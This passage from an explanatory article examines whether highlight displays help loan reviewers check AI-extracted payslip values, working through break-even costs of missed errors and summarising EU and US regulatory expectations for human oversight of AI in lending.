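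The analysis also has to treat results from the same reviewer as related. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each and the tool helped some workers more than others. When the analysis treated all tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 88% of the time. This rose to 95% when the analysis recalculated the result with each worker left out in turn and based the interval on how much the result varied.

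### Is the time saved worth the missed errors?

A display can save time and prevent false rejections but also let more errors through, so the lender needs a way to weigh these effects against each other. The student experiment can illustrate the calculation, but it doesn't show what a lender would find, because half of the answers in the experiment were wrong and judging an answer took much longer than checking a payslip amount should.

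With highlights, students correctly judged right answers 5.66 percentage points more often and wrong answers 17.38 points less often. At these rates, highlights raise overall accuracy when fewer than about 25% of values are wrong, because 5.66 × (1 − *q*) is then greater than 17.38 × *q*, where *q* is the share of wrong values. Most extraction software would easily stay below that threshold. The table applies the students' rates to 10,000 values, of which 2% are wrong.

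| Outcome | Without highlights | With highlights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | 173 hours | 131 hours | 42 hours saved |
| Correct values rejected | 2,076 | 1,521 | 555 fewer |
| Wrong values accepted | 56 | 90 | 35 more |
| Correct judgments | 78.7% | 83.9% | 5.2 points higher |

The highlighted screen is faster and more accurate overall, but reviewers using it miss over 60% more errors. Leaving time aside, the lender loses by using it if a missed error costs more than about 16 false rejections (555 ÷ 35). Rechecking a correct payslip may take a few minutes, while approving a loan the applicant can't repay could cost thousands, so the threshold is easy to exceed.

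Including the time saved strengthens the case for highlights. The 42 hours saved come to about 73 minutes for each extra missed error. If a false rejection takes five minutes to resolve, avoiding 16 of them for each extra missed error saves another 80 minutes. Highlights would then save time overall as long as a missed error creates less than about two and a half hours of work.

Lijo calls this kind of threshold the break-even defect cost. He calculated it for a published experiment in which some consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model did badly at it. Those who also got an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without the model, but were right 60.0% of the time instead of 84.5%. Using the model saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

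The threshold also depends on how often the software is wrong. At the students' rates, a missed error would have to cost more than about 65 times as much as a false rejection if 0.5% of values are wrong, but only about five times as much if 6% are. These figures are uncertain because the students' 5.66-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance. If it is, highlights prevent no false rejections, and the lender gains only the time saved.

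A lender running its own trial should weight the catch rates by how often each fault occurs in its real data. Suppose highlights raise the catch rate for misread digits from 70% to 90% and lower it for omissions from 40% to 30%. If the software makes equal numbers of both faults, the overall catch rate rises by five points. If four in five faults are omissions, it falls by four points. Without this weighting, a trial that seeds equal numbers of each fault would show a five-point gain from highlights in both cases.

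### What do regulators require?

Regulators in the European Union and the United States expect people to oversee important AI systems, but the rules and guidance described here don't require a trial with seeded errors.

Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. It sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. High-risk systems include AI used to judge whether a person is creditworthy. Software that only copies figures from a payslip may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

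On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

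The guidance excludes generative AI, such as a language model that reads a payslip and writes out the values. It also excludes rule-based software not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which probably includes a simple text search that draws the boxes. A neural network that scores candidate values might be covered, because the agencies apply their principles to other kinds of AI. For tools outside the guidance, banks should choose controls under their own risk management practices.

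For models that the guidance does cover, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring performance over time, including for vendor products. An organisation could similarly compare extracted values with an answer key, but this would measure only the software's errors. A seeded trial also measures how many of those errors the reviewer misses.

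The agencies are still working out how to supervise generative AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced the April guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also mentions a planned request for information on how banks use generative AI. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said examiners had begun asking banks about AI in lending and know-your-customer checks, including how people oversee it.

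On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, which federal agencies now call "Super Intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC lists AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the framework's second-highest risk tier. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

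The OCC's framework does, however, tell examiners to look at whether human oversight is substantive. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports that reviewers may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject an output, and that high volumes of approvals may undermine oversight. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), from the law firm Steptoe, adds that merely naming a human reviewer may not be enough. A catch rate measured at reviewers' normal pace would be direct evidence of whether oversight is substantive.

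The National Law Review also advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important AI outputs, including sources, approvals and overrides. A lender that seeds errors in live files would have to label them in those records, or an examiner could later mistake a seeded income figure for a software error.
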